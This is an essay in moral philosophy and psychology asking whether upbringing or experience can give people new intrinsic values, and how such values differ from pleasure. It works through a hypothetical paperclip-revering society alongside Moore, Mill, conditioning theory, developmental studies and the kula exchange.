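# Can Upbringing or Experience Instil Intrinsic Values, and How Do Such Values Differ from Pleasure?

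## What the question asks and the terms it needs

In ethics, the intrinsic value of a thing is the value it has in itself or for its own sake. Instrumental value is the value a thing has because of what it brings about. Money is the stock example, since people want it for what it buys. Philosophers have argued since ancient Greece about which things have intrinsic value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* reproduces one of the most comprehensive lists, by the philosopher William Frankena, which includes life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, peace, adventure and a good reputation.

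Much of what people care about comes from parents, teachers and childhood stories. Could upbringing, or some other kind of experience, also give people an intrinsic value they did not have before? And would such a value be the same sort of thing as the value of pleasure, which children seem to appreciate without being taught? The answers depend largely on what "intrinsic value" means. Philosophers use the phrase in more than one way, and on one common reading the answer to the first question is no, whatever the evidence about children shows.

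### The paperclip society

Suppose a society raises its children on stories in which heroes rescue paperclips from furnaces and villains melt them down. Adults handle paperclips with care and look grave when one snaps. The children grow up wanting paperclips to exist, whether or not they are useful. They would rather there were a crate of paperclips on some dead moon than not, even though nobody will ever use them or enjoy looking at them. The paperclips come from a thought experiment about a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips.

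Paperclips have an advantage over a serious example such as honesty, because few people have prior convictions about them. Most readers already think honesty is worth caring about, so if the stories taught honesty, they could hardly tell whether the lessons or the merits of honesty were swaying their judgement. But because paperclips are a silly thing to value, a reader may conclude that nobody could *really* care about them, when the only evidence is that the reader doesn't.

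The example comes in three versions. In the taught case, the concern for paperclips grows out of stories, praise and example over a whole childhood. In the implanted case, someone produces the same concern directly, by conditioning or brain surgery, and the person wakes up caring about paperclips without knowing why. In the pleasure case, someone changes only what the person enjoys. Seeing or touching a paperclip now gives them pleasure, and they seek paperclips out for that pleasure, so they would not care about the crate on the dead moon.

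### Three claims in one phrase

Suppose a visitor reports that in this society paperclips have intrinsic value. The visitor could mean any of these:

- The people there value paperclips for their own sake.
- Paperclips are worth valuing for their own sake. Philosophers call this final value.
- Paperclips have a worth that depends only on their own nature, and not on their effects, their relations to other things or anyone's attitude to them. This is intrinsic value in the strict sense.

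Valuing something for its own sake is a fact about a person's mind. In *Trying to convince Spencer to be a utilitarian* (2025), Spencer Greenberg, host of the Clearer Thinking podcast, uses "intrinsic values" in this psychological sense, to mean whatever people care about fundamentally and not as a means to something else. His research sorted these values into 22 categories, including nature, longevity and truth. The concept is easy to misunderstand. In an earlier episode, *Moral Discourse and the Value of Philosophy* (2021), Greenberg recalled that his team taught the participants in their main study what an intrinsic value is, quizzed them on it, and then discarded about half the data because so many had not understood.

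Final value is a different matter, and no survey could establish it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces the idea with a chain of questions that starts with why it is good to help people in need. It is good because it is good that their needs be met, and that may be good because it pleases them. We can then ask why their being pleased is good. Eventually the only answer left is that it just is, and whatever is good in this way explains the goodness of everything before it in the chain.

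A citizen of the paperclip society can go through the same routine. She guards a warehouse to keep the damp out, and she keeps the damp out so that the paperclips don't rust away. She doesn't want them to rust away because she thinks it is simply good that there are paperclips. An observer can learn what she values for its own sake from where her answers stop. Stopping there firmly doesn't settle whether the existence of paperclips deserves to be valued that way.

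### Worth that depends on something else

The strict sense comes from the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore. In "The Conception of Intrinsic Value" (1922) he defined a kind of value as intrinsic when the question whether a thing has it, and in what degree, turns solely on the thing's own internal nature. It follows that a thing cannot gain or lose intrinsic value while remaining exactly as it was. It follows too that a perfect duplicate must have exactly as much of it as the original. (Moore's better-known advice, to picture a thing existing entirely alone and ask whether it would still be good, applies much the same idea.)

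In "Two Distinctions in Goodness" (1983), Christine Korsgaard argued that the contrast ethicists had long drawn between "intrinsic" and "instrumental" value mixes two distinctions. The first is whether a thing is good as an end or as a means, and the proper words for it are "final" and "instrumental". The second is where its goodness comes from. A thing has intrinsic value if its goodness comes from its nonrelational properties, the ones it has regardless of anything else, and extrinsic value if its goodness comes from its relations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives being round as an example of a nonrelational property and being loved as an example of a relational one.

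Once the two distinctions are separated, a thing can be good as an end because of its relations to other things. Korsgaard's example is a gorgeously enamelled frying pan, which is good for its own sake because of the part it plays in people's lives. Shelly Kagan suggested the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen, in "A Distinction in Value" (2000), used a dress that had belonged to Princess Diana. People may treasure the dress for itself because it was hers, with no plan to wear or sell it. An exact copy would have the same internal properties but would not matter in that way. If the dress merits being treasured like this, it has final value without corresponding intrinsic value in Moore's sense.

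W. D. Ross would have disputed cases like these. He thought that only facts could be good in themselves, so he would have placed the value in the fact that a dress of Diana's still exists, rather than in the dress. Her ownership is part of that fact, so final and strictly intrinsic value coincide again. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen replied that this reverses the explanation, because people want the dress to survive on account of the dress. That seems right as a description of how collectors and mourners think, though it doesn't show that they think correctly. For the paperclip society, the most plausible version of Ross's view places the value in the fact that people have the paperclips they love. The citizens would reject this, since they want the crate on the dead moon as well.

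### Realism, anti-realism and "terminal" goods

Moral realism is the view that some things have worth regardless of anyone's attitude to them. Anti-realists deny this and typically explain talk of worth as expressing, or depending on, what people care about.

Realists and anti-realists can mean different things by the same words, as the philosopher Sharon Hewitt Rawlette points out in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Sharon Hewitt Rawlette on why pleasure and pain are the only things*. An anti-realist may call something good as an end in itself while holding that its goodness depends on somebody's desire for it. Rawlette, a realist who thinks that only pleasure is intrinsically good, would call that a "terminal" good and keep "intrinsic" for what is good purely in virtue of its own properties. *Precis of The Feeling of Value*, the summary of her book, gives a piece of cake as an example of a merely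 instrumental good, because it is good only for the pleasure it causes in whoever eats it. Unlike the cake, paperclips in the taught case are valued by people who want nothing further from them, so an anti-realist could call them a terminal good for that society. They would still not be an intrinsic good in Rawlette's sense, because on the anti-realist's account their goodness would disappear along with the desire.

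Anti-realism does not dissolve the whole inquiry. Some anti-realists take "this is good" to be closer to a cheer than to a statement of fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that even they have to distinguish judging a thing good for its own sake from judging it good for the sake of something else. Anti-realists can also deny that caring about something makes it worth caring about. Tyler John, Greenberg's guest on the 2025 episode of Clearer Thinking, rejects realism but argues for utilitarianism as the best expression of the values he holds after reflection. He also describes convictions that he would have listed as intrinsic values when he was a student, but that he gave up because of his ethics classes. By that standard, the paperclip society's concern for paperclips would still have to hold up under reflection.

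### How the claims come apart

If the citizen in the warehouse would guard the paperclips without pay or praise, and takes no particular pleasure in it, then she values paperclips for their own sake. This is true even if paperclips merit no more concern than any other bent wire. In that case, she is probably mistaken about how much paperclips matter, though not about her own mind.

A well-known puzzle shows the same gap. An evil demon threatens people with severe suffering unless they value him for his own sake. The threat gives them a reason to value him, and anyone who managed it would do so sincerely, but the demon would be no better than before. Philosophers call this the wrong kind of reason problem, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they still disagree about how it affects the idea that being good is the same as being worth valuing. The same point seems to apply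 to the paperclip society. If the elders shame any child who treats a paperclip carelessly, the child has a reason to start caring about paperclips, but the shaming, like the demon's threat, doesn't make paperclips any better.

The claim that upbringing can create intrinsic value in the strict sense fails for a simpler reason. Teaching people stories about a paperclip doesn't change the wire, so on Moore's definition no amount of teaching can change the paperclip's intrinsic value. The same would hold for anything else a society taught people to value. Upbringing changes people, and it can at most bring about more of what already has intrinsic value, as a happy childhood does if pleasure has it. The definition alone settles the question, so evidence about children is irrelevant.

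Someone defending the society could argue that its paperclips have acquired final value. Diana's dress did not merit special care when it left the workshop but perhaps came to merit it later, and the same might happen to paperclips once a people has built its festivals and funerals around them. This isn't absurd, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. The dress matters because of a person who mattered anyway, and Lincoln's pen matters because of the end of slavery, whereas the paperclips would matter because people had come to think that they mattered. If that were enough, no people could be wrong about what to treasure, so long as they had treasured it for long enough. Certain anti-realists might accept that result, but it needs an argument, and the example of the dress doesn't provide one.

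Whether a society values paperclips for their own sake is a separate question from whether paperclips are valuable in themselves. People go wrong when they use evidence about one to answer the other. Some infer from the strength of the society's devotion that paperclips must be valuable in themselves. Others are sure that they aren't, and infer that the devotion must really be a wish for approval or comfort.

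### Two kinds of hedonism

Pleasure is the obvious thing to compare a taught value with, and two views about it are called "hedonism". Hedonism about value is the view that only pleasure is good in itself and only suffering is bad in itself. Psychological hedonism is the view that people ultimately want only their own pleasure and the absence of pain.

If psychological hedonism is true, the taught case cannot happen as described. The woman in the warehouse must be seeking some satisfaction of her own, perhaps a clear conscience, so the taught case is a disguised pleasure case. If hedonism about value is true, she may be as devoted as she seems, but the thing she is devoted to has no worth beyond the pleasure it gives. Neither view entails the other. A hedonist about value can accept that people pursue many things besides pleasure for their own sake.

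Psychological hedonism often appeals to people because its terms shift in meaning. In the 2021 episode of Clearer Thinking, Greenberg mentions a protester who sets himself on fire for a cause, and the people who insist that even he must have thought it better for himself in some sense. His guest Ronny Fernandez, then a doctoral student in philosophy, replies that this is close to trivially true if it means only that people act on their preferences, and that a person whose preferences are all about others would then count as selfish. The essay *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* makes the related point that a writer who takes ibuprofen for a headache partway through a blog post will feel less pain, but that need not be the only or main reason for taking it. Similarly, the fact that paperclips please the people who care about them would not show whether they care for the sake of being pleased,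 so the question needs a proper test.

### The order of the questions

The best place to start in judging the paperclip society is its psychology. We need to know how the concern for paperclips formed, and whether the stories gave people a new end or only a new route to ends they already had. We also need to know whether the adults hold the value for its own sake, or whether it would fade if the approval and the pleasure went away. If it would fade, there is no new end to assess, and most of what remains is a question about approval or pleasure.

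If upbringing can instil an intrinsic value, the next question is how that value differs from pleasure. We compare the taught value with a taught taste for paperclips, then consider the hedonist's claim that feeling pleasure shows us its worth in a way that no story could show us the worth of paperclips. We then return to the value's history, this time because a citizen who learns that her devotion came from stories may wonder whether she should keep it and whether it was ever hers.

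A further question is whether getting what she wants, a world with more paperclips, is good for her. The worth of paperclips doesn't settle this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a villain in excellent health. His health is good for him, but one can still deny that it is a good thing that he is healthy.

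## How upbringing and experience give a person a new end

Nobody is born caring about paperclips, so the woman in the warehouse must have come to care about them later. If all she learned as a child was that rescuing paperclips earns praise, the stories gave her a new means to something she already wanted. Her upbringing gave her a new end only if she came to want the paperclips whether or not praise follows. Most people who try to explain how this could happen start with things a child wants anyway, such as food, comfort and attention, and try to show how wanting these leads the child to want something else for its own sake.

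### From means to end by association

The English clergyman John Gay gave an influential early account in a 1731 essay on virtue. He was arguing partly against Francis Hutcheson, who thought that people approve of kindness because they have a moral sense. Gay thought ordinary experience was enough to explain this approval. In his account, we notice that something makes us happier, we attach pleasure to it, and after a while we can't think of the one without the other. According to Lustila (2017), in *John Gay and the Birth of Utilitarianism*, Gay held that motives acquired this way feel like instincts to the people who have them.

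Gay's own example was the lover of money. He first sees what money can do for him, then enjoys having it, and eventually wants it without thinking about what it can do for him or about spending it. Gay also remarked that people deliberate from "resting places", settled principles that save them from working out afresh what will make them happy. The citizen in the interview, whose explanations stopped at its being simply good that there are paperclips, may only have reached a resting place. She may have forgotten the reason for her principle rather than stopped needing one, and an observer couldn't tell which. She probably couldn't either.

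David Hartley, a physician, heard about Gay's idea around 1730 and built a general theory of the mind on it, which he published in 1749 as *Observations on Man, His Frame, His Duty, and His Expectations*. He too starts with money, because obviously no child is born loving it. Children see that money buys treats, that other people prize it, and that the rich get attention and fine clothes. Each of these observations adds some desire to the idea of money, until a child would rather keep a coin than have a treat right away. Hartley also used the theory to explain why, he thought, most people feel differently about the same sum in gold, in silver and in notes, and why the love of money tends to grow with age, especially once a person's other pleasures have faded.

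Hartley used "counter-associations" to explain why most people aren't misers. Young people want particular things badly enough to spend their money on them. Experience teaches everyone that riches don't prevent illness or death, and people absorbed in learning or fame have little attention left for hoarding. By the same reasoning, a citizen could stop valuing paperclips if she had to sell hers to eat, or if she travelled abroad and found that nobody there cared about them.

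Some of what Hartley describes is only a change of means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hartley* illustrates his idea of "transference" with a child who at first enjoys playing with new toys and then enjoys being known as the good child who owns them. Eventually she has to choose between playing with the toys and keeping them on a shelf for display. Her attachment has changed, but the toys on the shelf are still a means, now to admiration. Hartley thought the process could go further. Kindness brings company, thanks, honour and the hope of heaven, and he argued that these associations can become strong enough for a person to suffer real pain for others without expecting any reward, even the pleasure of having helped. He took this to prove that disinterested benevolence exists, but it better supports the weaker claim that such benevolence could grow out of selfish beginnings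 if association works as he says.

John Stuart Mill, in chapter 4 of *Utilitarianism* (1863), used the theory to defend his claim that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end. He thought the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it, so he had to explain why people also desire other things, including virtue and money. He answered that these things start out as means to happiness and become part of it. Money, he argued, is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, yet the desire to have it is often stronger than the desire to use it, and keeps growing as the desires it could satisfy fade. The same happens with virtue, and with power and fame, though Mill allows that power and fame also carry some immediate pleasure of their own. The main difference is that people who love virtue for itself benefit the people around them, which lovers of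 money and power often do not.

Mill also says that if somebody's will to be virtuous is weak, a teacher can strengthen it only by getting him to think of virtue as pleasant or of its absence as painful. Once his will is firm, he acts from habit without thinking of either. Mill admits that people can go on willing from habit what they no longer desire for itself, so we could also misread the woman in the warehouse by mistaking a habit for a concern. She might check the locks every night only because she has done so for thirty years. In that case she has a routine but no particular concern for paperclips, and she wouldn't care about the crate on the dead moon.

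### Moore's complaint about the coins

Moore thought that Mill had contradicted himself. In *Hedonism*, the third chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore points out that by happiness Mill means pleasure and the absence of pain, but Mill also admits that people want money for itself, as a part of happiness. This would make the actual coins a part of somebody's pleasant feelings. Moore replies that if we can say that, we can say that a cab-horse is indistinguishable from St Paul's Cathedral. He thinks Mill needed money to be merely a means but had conceded that people want it as an end, so Mill tried to reconcile the two claims by treating a means to happiness as a part of it.

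The best reply on Mill's behalf is that he meant having money, not the coins themselves, to be the ingredient of happiness. He says that the mere possession of money makes the miser happy, and that people who love virtue for its own sake take pleasure in being conscious of it. Having money, or knowing oneself to be honest, can be part of a happy life without being part of a feeling. This reading fits Mill's description of happiness as a concrete whole with many parts. It also fits his insistence that people want music and health for themselves, not as contributions to some further thing called happiness.

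Mill's reply accounts for the miser's love of coins, but it leaves him with a dilemma. If happiness is a whole life with money, music and honesty among its parts, then it is more than pleasure and the absence of pain, and Mill has given up the hedonism he set out to prove. If he defines happiness as only pleasure and the absence of pain, then what the miser wants for its own sake is a pleasant feeling about his money, and the money is still a means. Under that definition, anyone taught to value something, even paperclips, would want only the pleasant feeling about it for its own sake.

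Moore's more useful criticism in *Hedonism* is that Mill confuses a pleasant thought with the thought of a pleasure. The woman may find it pleasant to think of a dry warehouse full of paperclips, and perhaps she wouldn't bother with the damp if she didn't, but she is thinking about paperclips, not her own enjoyment. Neuroscientists have since found that wanting something and enjoying it can occur separately, which makes it even harder to accept Mill's claim that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are the same. Association requires only the pleasant thought, so one can accept Gay's and Hartley's account of how new ends form while rejecting Mill's conclusion that people desire only happiness.

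### Conditioning, and why a value might not fade

Gay, Hartley and Mill are vague about how quickly associations form and whether they wear off. Psychologists who study conditioning have a simple rule for both, which Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in a fuller form in 1972:

V ← V + α(λ − V)

V is how strongly a child expects something good from a paperclip, and λ is how good the thing that follows actually is. Each experience moves V a fraction α of the way towards λ, where α is between 0 and 1, so a higher α means faster learning. Suppose that praise worth 10 follows every time a child rescues a paperclip, and that α is 0.3. The first rescue raises V from 0 to 3, because 0.3 × (10 − 0) = 3. The second adds 0.3 × 7 = 2.1, which brings V to 5.1. If the adults stop praising after five rescues, λ drops to 0, and each further rescue removes 30% of the remaining expectation.

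| Rescue | V while praise follows | V after the praise stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 6.6 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 1.4 |

Five more unrewarded rescues would leave about 0.2. If values always worked this way, adults would lose the ones they learned as children within a few weeks of leaving home. Some do, but many keep them.

The rewards may never fully stop. The woman still lives among people who admire her work, and an occasional compliment may be enough, since animals rewarded irregularly carry on for longer once the rewards end. (The simple rule above doesn't predict this.) Fading also probably doesn't erase what was learned. Pavlov's dogs, once trained to stop salivating at a signal, often started again after a rest.

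But these repairs leave a more basic problem. The rule describes how a thing becomes a sign of reward, and a new end requires more than that. V stands for an expectation of something *else*. A dog that salivates at a bell expects food and doesn't want more bells. Similarly, if the child's V stayed at 8.3 for the rest of her life, she would always expect praise from paperclips, which is different from valuing them for their own sake.

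In "The Functional Autonomy of Motives" (1937), the Harvard psychologist Gordon Allport argued that a motive can grow out of an earlier one and then continue independently of it, just as a grown tree no longer feeds on the seed it came from. He thought his colleagues were wrong to look for the original reward behind every adult motive. His examples include a former sailor who longs for the sea although he no longer earns his living there, and a craftsman who can't bring himself to do a sloppy job even though his income no longer depends on his standards. He also cited an experiment in which W. C. Olson painted rats' ears with collodion, an irritating film. The rats kept scratching after Olson had removed the film and could find no irritation left.

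Allport's examples are convincing as descriptions, and most people know somebody like the craftsman, but functional autonomy explains little. Calling the craftsman's motive autonomous just means that it persists without its old support, which is what we wanted to understand. The rats don't help much either. They illustrate a habit outliving its purpose, but it would be odd to say that they valued scratching. Allport himself later distinguished this kind of persistence from the interests and values that a person builds a life around.

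### Desires that supply their own reward

Timothy Schroeder offers something closer to an explanation in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004). He starts from the brain's reward system, which releases a signal, largely through dopamine, that changes later behaviour. On his theory, to want something for its own sake is to have a mind that treats it as a reward, so that representing it as having come about tends to produce this learning signal. Most people assume instead that we count something as a reward because we already want it or because it feels good. On Schroeder's view, pleasure and motivation usually accompany the desire but are not what it consists in. Nomy Arpaly and Schroeder defend the same view in *In Praise of Desire* (2014).

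This gives an answer to the puzzle about fading. If the woman's brain has come to treat the safety of paperclips as a reward, then finding the warehouse dry is a rewarded trial. We can alter the update rule to show roughly what difference this makes, though the altered rule is only an illustration and isn't part of Schroeder's theory. Suppose that, once the praise has stopped, the sight of a safe paperclip is itself rewarding in proportion to V, so that λ is 0.9 × V instead of 0. Each trial then removes 3% of V instead of 30%, and after five trials V has fallen from 8.3 to about 7.1, rather than to 1.4. If λ were equal to V, V would not fade at all.

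The theory explains what a new end is better than it explains how one begins. Something must first cause the brain to treat paperclips as a reward, and a signal for praise doesn't automatically become a substitute for praise. Critics also object that we can imagine someone who has lost the ability to learn from rewards but still wants her children to be well. Schroeder would answer that he is identifying what desire is in creatures like us, as chemists discovered what water is, and that what we can imagine doesn't settle the question. This seems a fair answer where human upbringing is concerned.

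Arpaly and Schroeder also describe a kind of desire that is easily mistaken for a new end. A person has a "realizer" desire when she wants something because it would amount to, rather than cause, what she already wants. Suppose a girl in the paperclip society wants above all to be a good citizen, and has learned that good citizens guard paperclips. To her, guarding them is being a good citizen, rather than a means to it in the way that buying a ticket is a means to travelling. But her concern still depends on the older desire. If the village decided tomorrow that good citizens look after bottle tops, she would switch to bottle tops without feeling that she had lost anything.

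### What children pick up from examples and stories

Conditioning needs rewards, but children seem able to learn a rule from watching an adult do something once. In *Young Children Attribute Normativity to Novel Actions without Pedagogy or Normative Language*, Marco Schmidt, Hannes Rakoczy and Michael Tomasello (2011) had three-year-olds watch an adult perform an action new to them. She never used words like "should" or "this is how it goes". The researchers varied whether she appeared to be teaching, and whether she acted as though she knew the action well or was making it up on the spot. A puppet then did something different. The children objected when the adult had treated the action as familiar, whether or not she had appeared to be teaching.

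Schmidt, Tomasello and two other colleagues ran a further study in which, this time, the adult did nothing to suggest that a rule existed. Three-year-olds still inferred one from a single arbitrary action and tried to enforce it on others who acted differently. *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (2016) calls children of this age "promiscuous normativists". If this is right, the elders of the paperclip society would need little formal teaching to pass on their norms. A child who sees her grandmother put a paperclip down with two hands may conclude that everyone should do it that way.

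However, a rule about how to treat paperclips is different from a desire that there be paperclips. Children protest in the same way when a puppet plays a game wrongly, but they don't want the game's pieces to exist for their own sake. In another experiment, Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2012) found that three-year-olds enforced moral rules on everyone but enforced the rules of a game mainly on members of their own group. Paperclip rules could be tested in the same way. A child who thinks that only her own people need to be careful with paperclips has probably learned a custom, while a child who is upset to hear of foreigners melting them down is closer to having the value.

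Stories might supply what bare examples lack, since they show characters caring about things and can lead the listener to care too. There is less evidence on this than one might expect. In *Can Classic Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Children?* (2014), Kang Lee, Victoria Talwar and colleagues left children aged three to seven alone with a toy after telling them not to peek at it. They then read each child a story and asked whether the child had peeked. "Pinocchio" and "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", in which liars suffer for lying, didn't make children more honest. The tale of George Washington and the cherry tree, in which the boy owns up and his father praises him, made children who had peeked more likely to admit it. When the researchers rewrote the ending so that Washington lied and suffered for it, the effect disappeared.

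So a story can change what children do, at least for the next few minutes. But the story that worked was the one in which honesty led to a good outcome, and the children may have learned that confessing pleases adults, which would be a new means to an end they already had. We can't infer from a single afternoon's experiment what ten years of paperclip stories would do, and a study that long is unlikely to get ethical approval.

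### The kula shells

Anthropology offers real societies in place of the experiment. In *Argonauts of the Western Pacific* (1922), Bronisław Malinowski described an exchange called the kula among islands off the eastern end of New Guinea. Men made long, dangerous canoe voyages to exchange red shell necklaces, which travelled clockwise round the ring of islands, and white shell armbands, which travelled the other way. People seldom wore them, and many of the armbands were too small for anyone to wear. Nobody kept an ornament for long. The finest pieces had names and histories, and Malinowski compared them to the Crown Jewels, which he also considered ugly, useless and precious. He reported that people handled the shells for long periods and laid them on a dying man to comfort him.

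The kula is good evidence that people can become attached to objects as pointless as paperclips, since a whole region did. Children there presumably learned the attachment by watching adults and listening to them talk about famous shells. It is less clear whether the islanders valued the shells for their own sake. Success in the kula brought a man renown and dependable partners overseas, and ordinary trade in useful goods went on alongside it. Nancy Munn, who studied the kula on the island of Gawa, stressed the fame that a man gains as his name travels with the shells, so some of the islanders' devotion must have been to reputation. Kula shells are also meant to be passed on, and a shell that nobody could ever give away would seem to lose most of its point. The citizens don't feel that way about their crate on the dead moon.

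### Making a rule one's own

Many children start by following a rule because they have to and end by believing in it. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, the psychologists behind self-determination theory, call this change internalisation. They distinguish four ways in which something other than enjoyment can move a person to act, running from the least internalised to the most. In the paperclip society they would look like this:

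- External regulation: a girl guards the paperclips to earn a sweet or avoid a scolding.
- Introjected regulation: nobody is watching any more, but she would feel guilty if she let them rust, and proud if she didn't.
- Identified regulation: she thinks that guarding them is important and would defend it if someone asked her.
- Integrated regulation: guarding them fits with her other values and her sense of who she is.

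Deci and Ryan don't think that everyone passes through these four points in order, though people often call them stages. A person can take up a new practice at any of them and can slip back. In their view, support for three needs moves people along: to feel that one's actions are one's own, to feel capable, and to feel close to other people.

Deci and three colleagues tested part of this in 1994 with a deliberately boring task, in which students watched a screen and pressed a key whenever a light appeared. The experimenters gave some students a reason for doing it, admitted that it was dull, and invited them to take part without pressuring them. Those students spent more time on the task later, when they were free to stop. Among students given little of this support, those who carried on tended to feel less free and enjoy the task less, which looks like introjection. This suggests that the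 elders should explain, sympathise and leave some room for refusal. Shaming may well produce an adult who guards the paperclips carefully, but quite possibly to avoid feeling bad.

Deci and Ryan's terms can mislead readers interested in intrinsic value. By "intrinsic motivation" they mean doing an activity because it is interesting or enjoyable. They count all four kinds of regulation above, even the fully integrated one, as *extrinsic* motivation, because the person acts for some result beyond the activity. The woman in the warehouse spends cold nights checking for damp to protect the paperclips, not because she enjoys it. Her motivation is extrinsic in their terms, but she may value the paperclips' survival for its own sake. A boy who loves sorting paperclips is intrinsically motivated to sort them, but might not care if someone threw them all away afterwards. Findings about "intrinsic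 motivation" are findings about enjoying activities, and people who cite them as findings about intrinsic values are usually making a mistake.

### When rewards get in the way

The most famous of those findings is that promising children a reward can reduce their interest in something they already enjoy. In *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward*, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett (1973) studied nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised one group a "Good Player" certificate for drawing, gave a second group the same certificate as a surprise afterwards, and gave a third group nothing. A week or two later, teachers put the pens out during free play while observers watched through a one-way mirror. The children who had been promised the certificate spent about 9% of their time drawing, compared with about 17% for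 those who had received nothing and 18% for those who had received the surprise.

The researchers' explanation is that the children who expected a reward came to see it as their reason for drawing, and so had less reason to draw once it was gone. The children given a surprise certificate received the same thing for the same activity, so it is hard to see on a simple conditioning account why promising it should do any harm. Psychologists have argued ever since about how general the effect is. It appears most reliably when people expect a tangible reward for an activity that already interested them.

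This is only limited evidence about values. The children already liked drawing, and they lost some of their enjoyment of it, or some of their inclination to do it. Nobody had tried to teach them that drawings matter. If guarding paperclips is dull, a reward can't spoil much enjoyment, but the explanation may still apply. A child who gets a coin for every paperclip she rescues can easily explain why she does it without supposing that paperclips matter. Hartley and Mill would expect the coins to make her fonder of paperclips, but Lepper and his colleagues give us some reason to think she would become fonder of the coins instead.

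### Believing that something matters without wanting it

Perhaps the elders could simply convince the children that paperclips matter. Some philosophers think this can work. In an interview on the Utilitarian Podcast, the philosopher Neil Sinhababu describes Michael Smith's view that a rational person who comes to believe she has a reason to do something will acquire a desire to do it. Sinhababu instead sides with David Hume, who thought that we get our goals from our desires and use our beliefs only to work out how to reach them.

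His evidence is the failure of gay conversion therapy. Many people were forced into it, but some took part because they sincerely believed that homosexuality was wrong and wanted to be right with God. They had every kind of reason to change that their beliefs could supply, including reasons about the afterlife. The people running the programmes also badly wanted them to work. If moral belief could generate desires in the way Smith proposes, we should expect it to have done so here, but Sinhababu says the attempt failed completely.

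Smith can reply that people who believe they have a reason but feel no corresponding desire are being irrational, and he never said that people are always rational. That protects his theory but doesn't help the elders, whose children may be irrational in this way. A stronger objection is that sexual desire may be a special case. It appears without anyone teaching it and is notoriously hard to redirect, while a child has no prior feelings about paperclips for the new desire to overcome. The failure of conversion therapy shows that sincere moral belief sometimes can't produce a desire that the believer is desperate to have, but not that moral belief never produces any desire.

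The example supports a broader conclusion than the one Sinhababu draws from it. Besides moral argument, some conversion therapists tried conditioning, pairing homosexual images with electric shocks or drugs that cause nausea, and that failed too. So conditioning, like belief, has trouble installing a desire where a strong one already stands in the way. In the implanted case, we can stipulate that the conditioning works, but the simple rule above doesn't justify assuming that enough pairings would do it.

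Sinhababu's positive view may explain why the society uses stories and not lectures. He thinks that moral judgements come from feelings, much as beliefs about colour come from seeing. When he remembers something mean he said fifteen years ago, he feels guilty, and what he did looks wrong to him. On this account, melting paperclips will look bad to a child who has cried over a melted paperclip in a story, and the child will then come to believe that it is bad. An elder who lectured the child would be trying to instil the belief before the feeling it should come from.

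### Choosing an end for a reason

In most of these accounts, a person acquires the new end without choosing it, usually while she is too young to have a say. David Schmidtz, in "Choosing Ends" (1994), argues that people can also acquire ends deliberately and for good reasons, even though choosing something for a reason seems to mean wanting it for the sake of something else rather than as an end in itself.

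Schmidtz's solution is what he calls a maieutic end, after the Greek word for midwifery, which a person achieves by coming to have other ends. Someone who wants a purpose in life has to settle on something in particular, such as medicine, and come to care about it for itself. Her wish for a purpose explains why she took up medicine, but it doesn't follow that she treats her patients in order to have a purpose. If she did, she would still have nothing that she cared about for itself.

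The same could happen with paperclips. Imagine a foreigner who marries into the society. She finds paperclips ridiculous, but she would like to share what her husband and children care about most. So she goes to the festivals, learns to spot rust and listens to the stories with as open a mind as she can manage. After some years she notices that she minds when one breaks. She had an excellent reason for acquiring the concern, and it was a reason about her family. When she picks a paperclip out of the mud now, she does it for the paperclip. (Agnes Callard has a different account of such changes, on which the person is reaching for a value that she can't yet fully appreciate.)

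Like the evil demon's threat, the foreigner's reason counts in favour of valuing paperclips without showing that they are worth valuing. Schmidtz can accept this, since he is explaining how it can be rational to take on an end, and a person might rationally take on a fairly silly one. But he can't promise that the attempt will succeed. The foreigner can choose to attend the festivals without being able to choose to care about paperclips, and she might attend for twenty years and feel nothing. Similarly, the people who entered conversion therapy voluntarily had what they saw as strong reasons for wanting different desires, but they didn't acquire them.

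## How to test whether a taught value is held for its own sake

A foreigner who attends the paperclip festivals for twenty years and feels nothing may know the same stories as the woman in the warehouse, handle paperclips with the same care and turn up on the same days. To tell them apart, we have to change their situation, in fact or in imagination, and see whether any concern for paperclips remains. Paperclips bring a citizen other things she might want, including useful objects, her neighbours' good opinion, a comfortable routine and a pleasant feeling. If she would still want paperclips to exist when they brought her none of these, she very probably wants them for their own sake.

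### Asking why until the answers stop

The simplest test is to keep asking someone why she values the thing. In David Hume's example from *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), a man says he exercises to stay healthy, and that he wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful. But if you ask why he hates pain, he can't give a reason, because he doesn't hate it on account of anything else. Hume, like Aristotle before him, thought that every such chain must end somewhere. If we wanted each thing only for the sake of the next, we would have no reason to want any of them.

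This shows that every chain of reasons ends, but not that they all end with the same reason. Hume's man stops at pain, and the woman stops at its being good that there are paperclips. A hedonist who thinks the woman has a further reason needs a separate argument for that.

People's answers about why they value something can also be wrong. As John Gay noticed, someone may stop giving reasons too early because they have forgotten an older one. People may also invent reasons. In "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who had to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right, but they put their choice down to quality, and nobody mentioned the position.

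Other people keep giving reasons after they have reached something they value for its own sake. Greenberg (2018), in *Intrinsic Values*, a talk at an effective altruism conference, mentions people who claim to cultivate friendships because it helps them improve the world, or to have fun so that they don't burn out. He doesn't believe them. He thinks people have several intrinsic values but their social circle approves of only one or two, so they present the rest as means to those. In the paperclip society, where the approved end is paperclips, we should expect some citizens to say that they sing at the festivals for the sake of paperclips when they just like singing.

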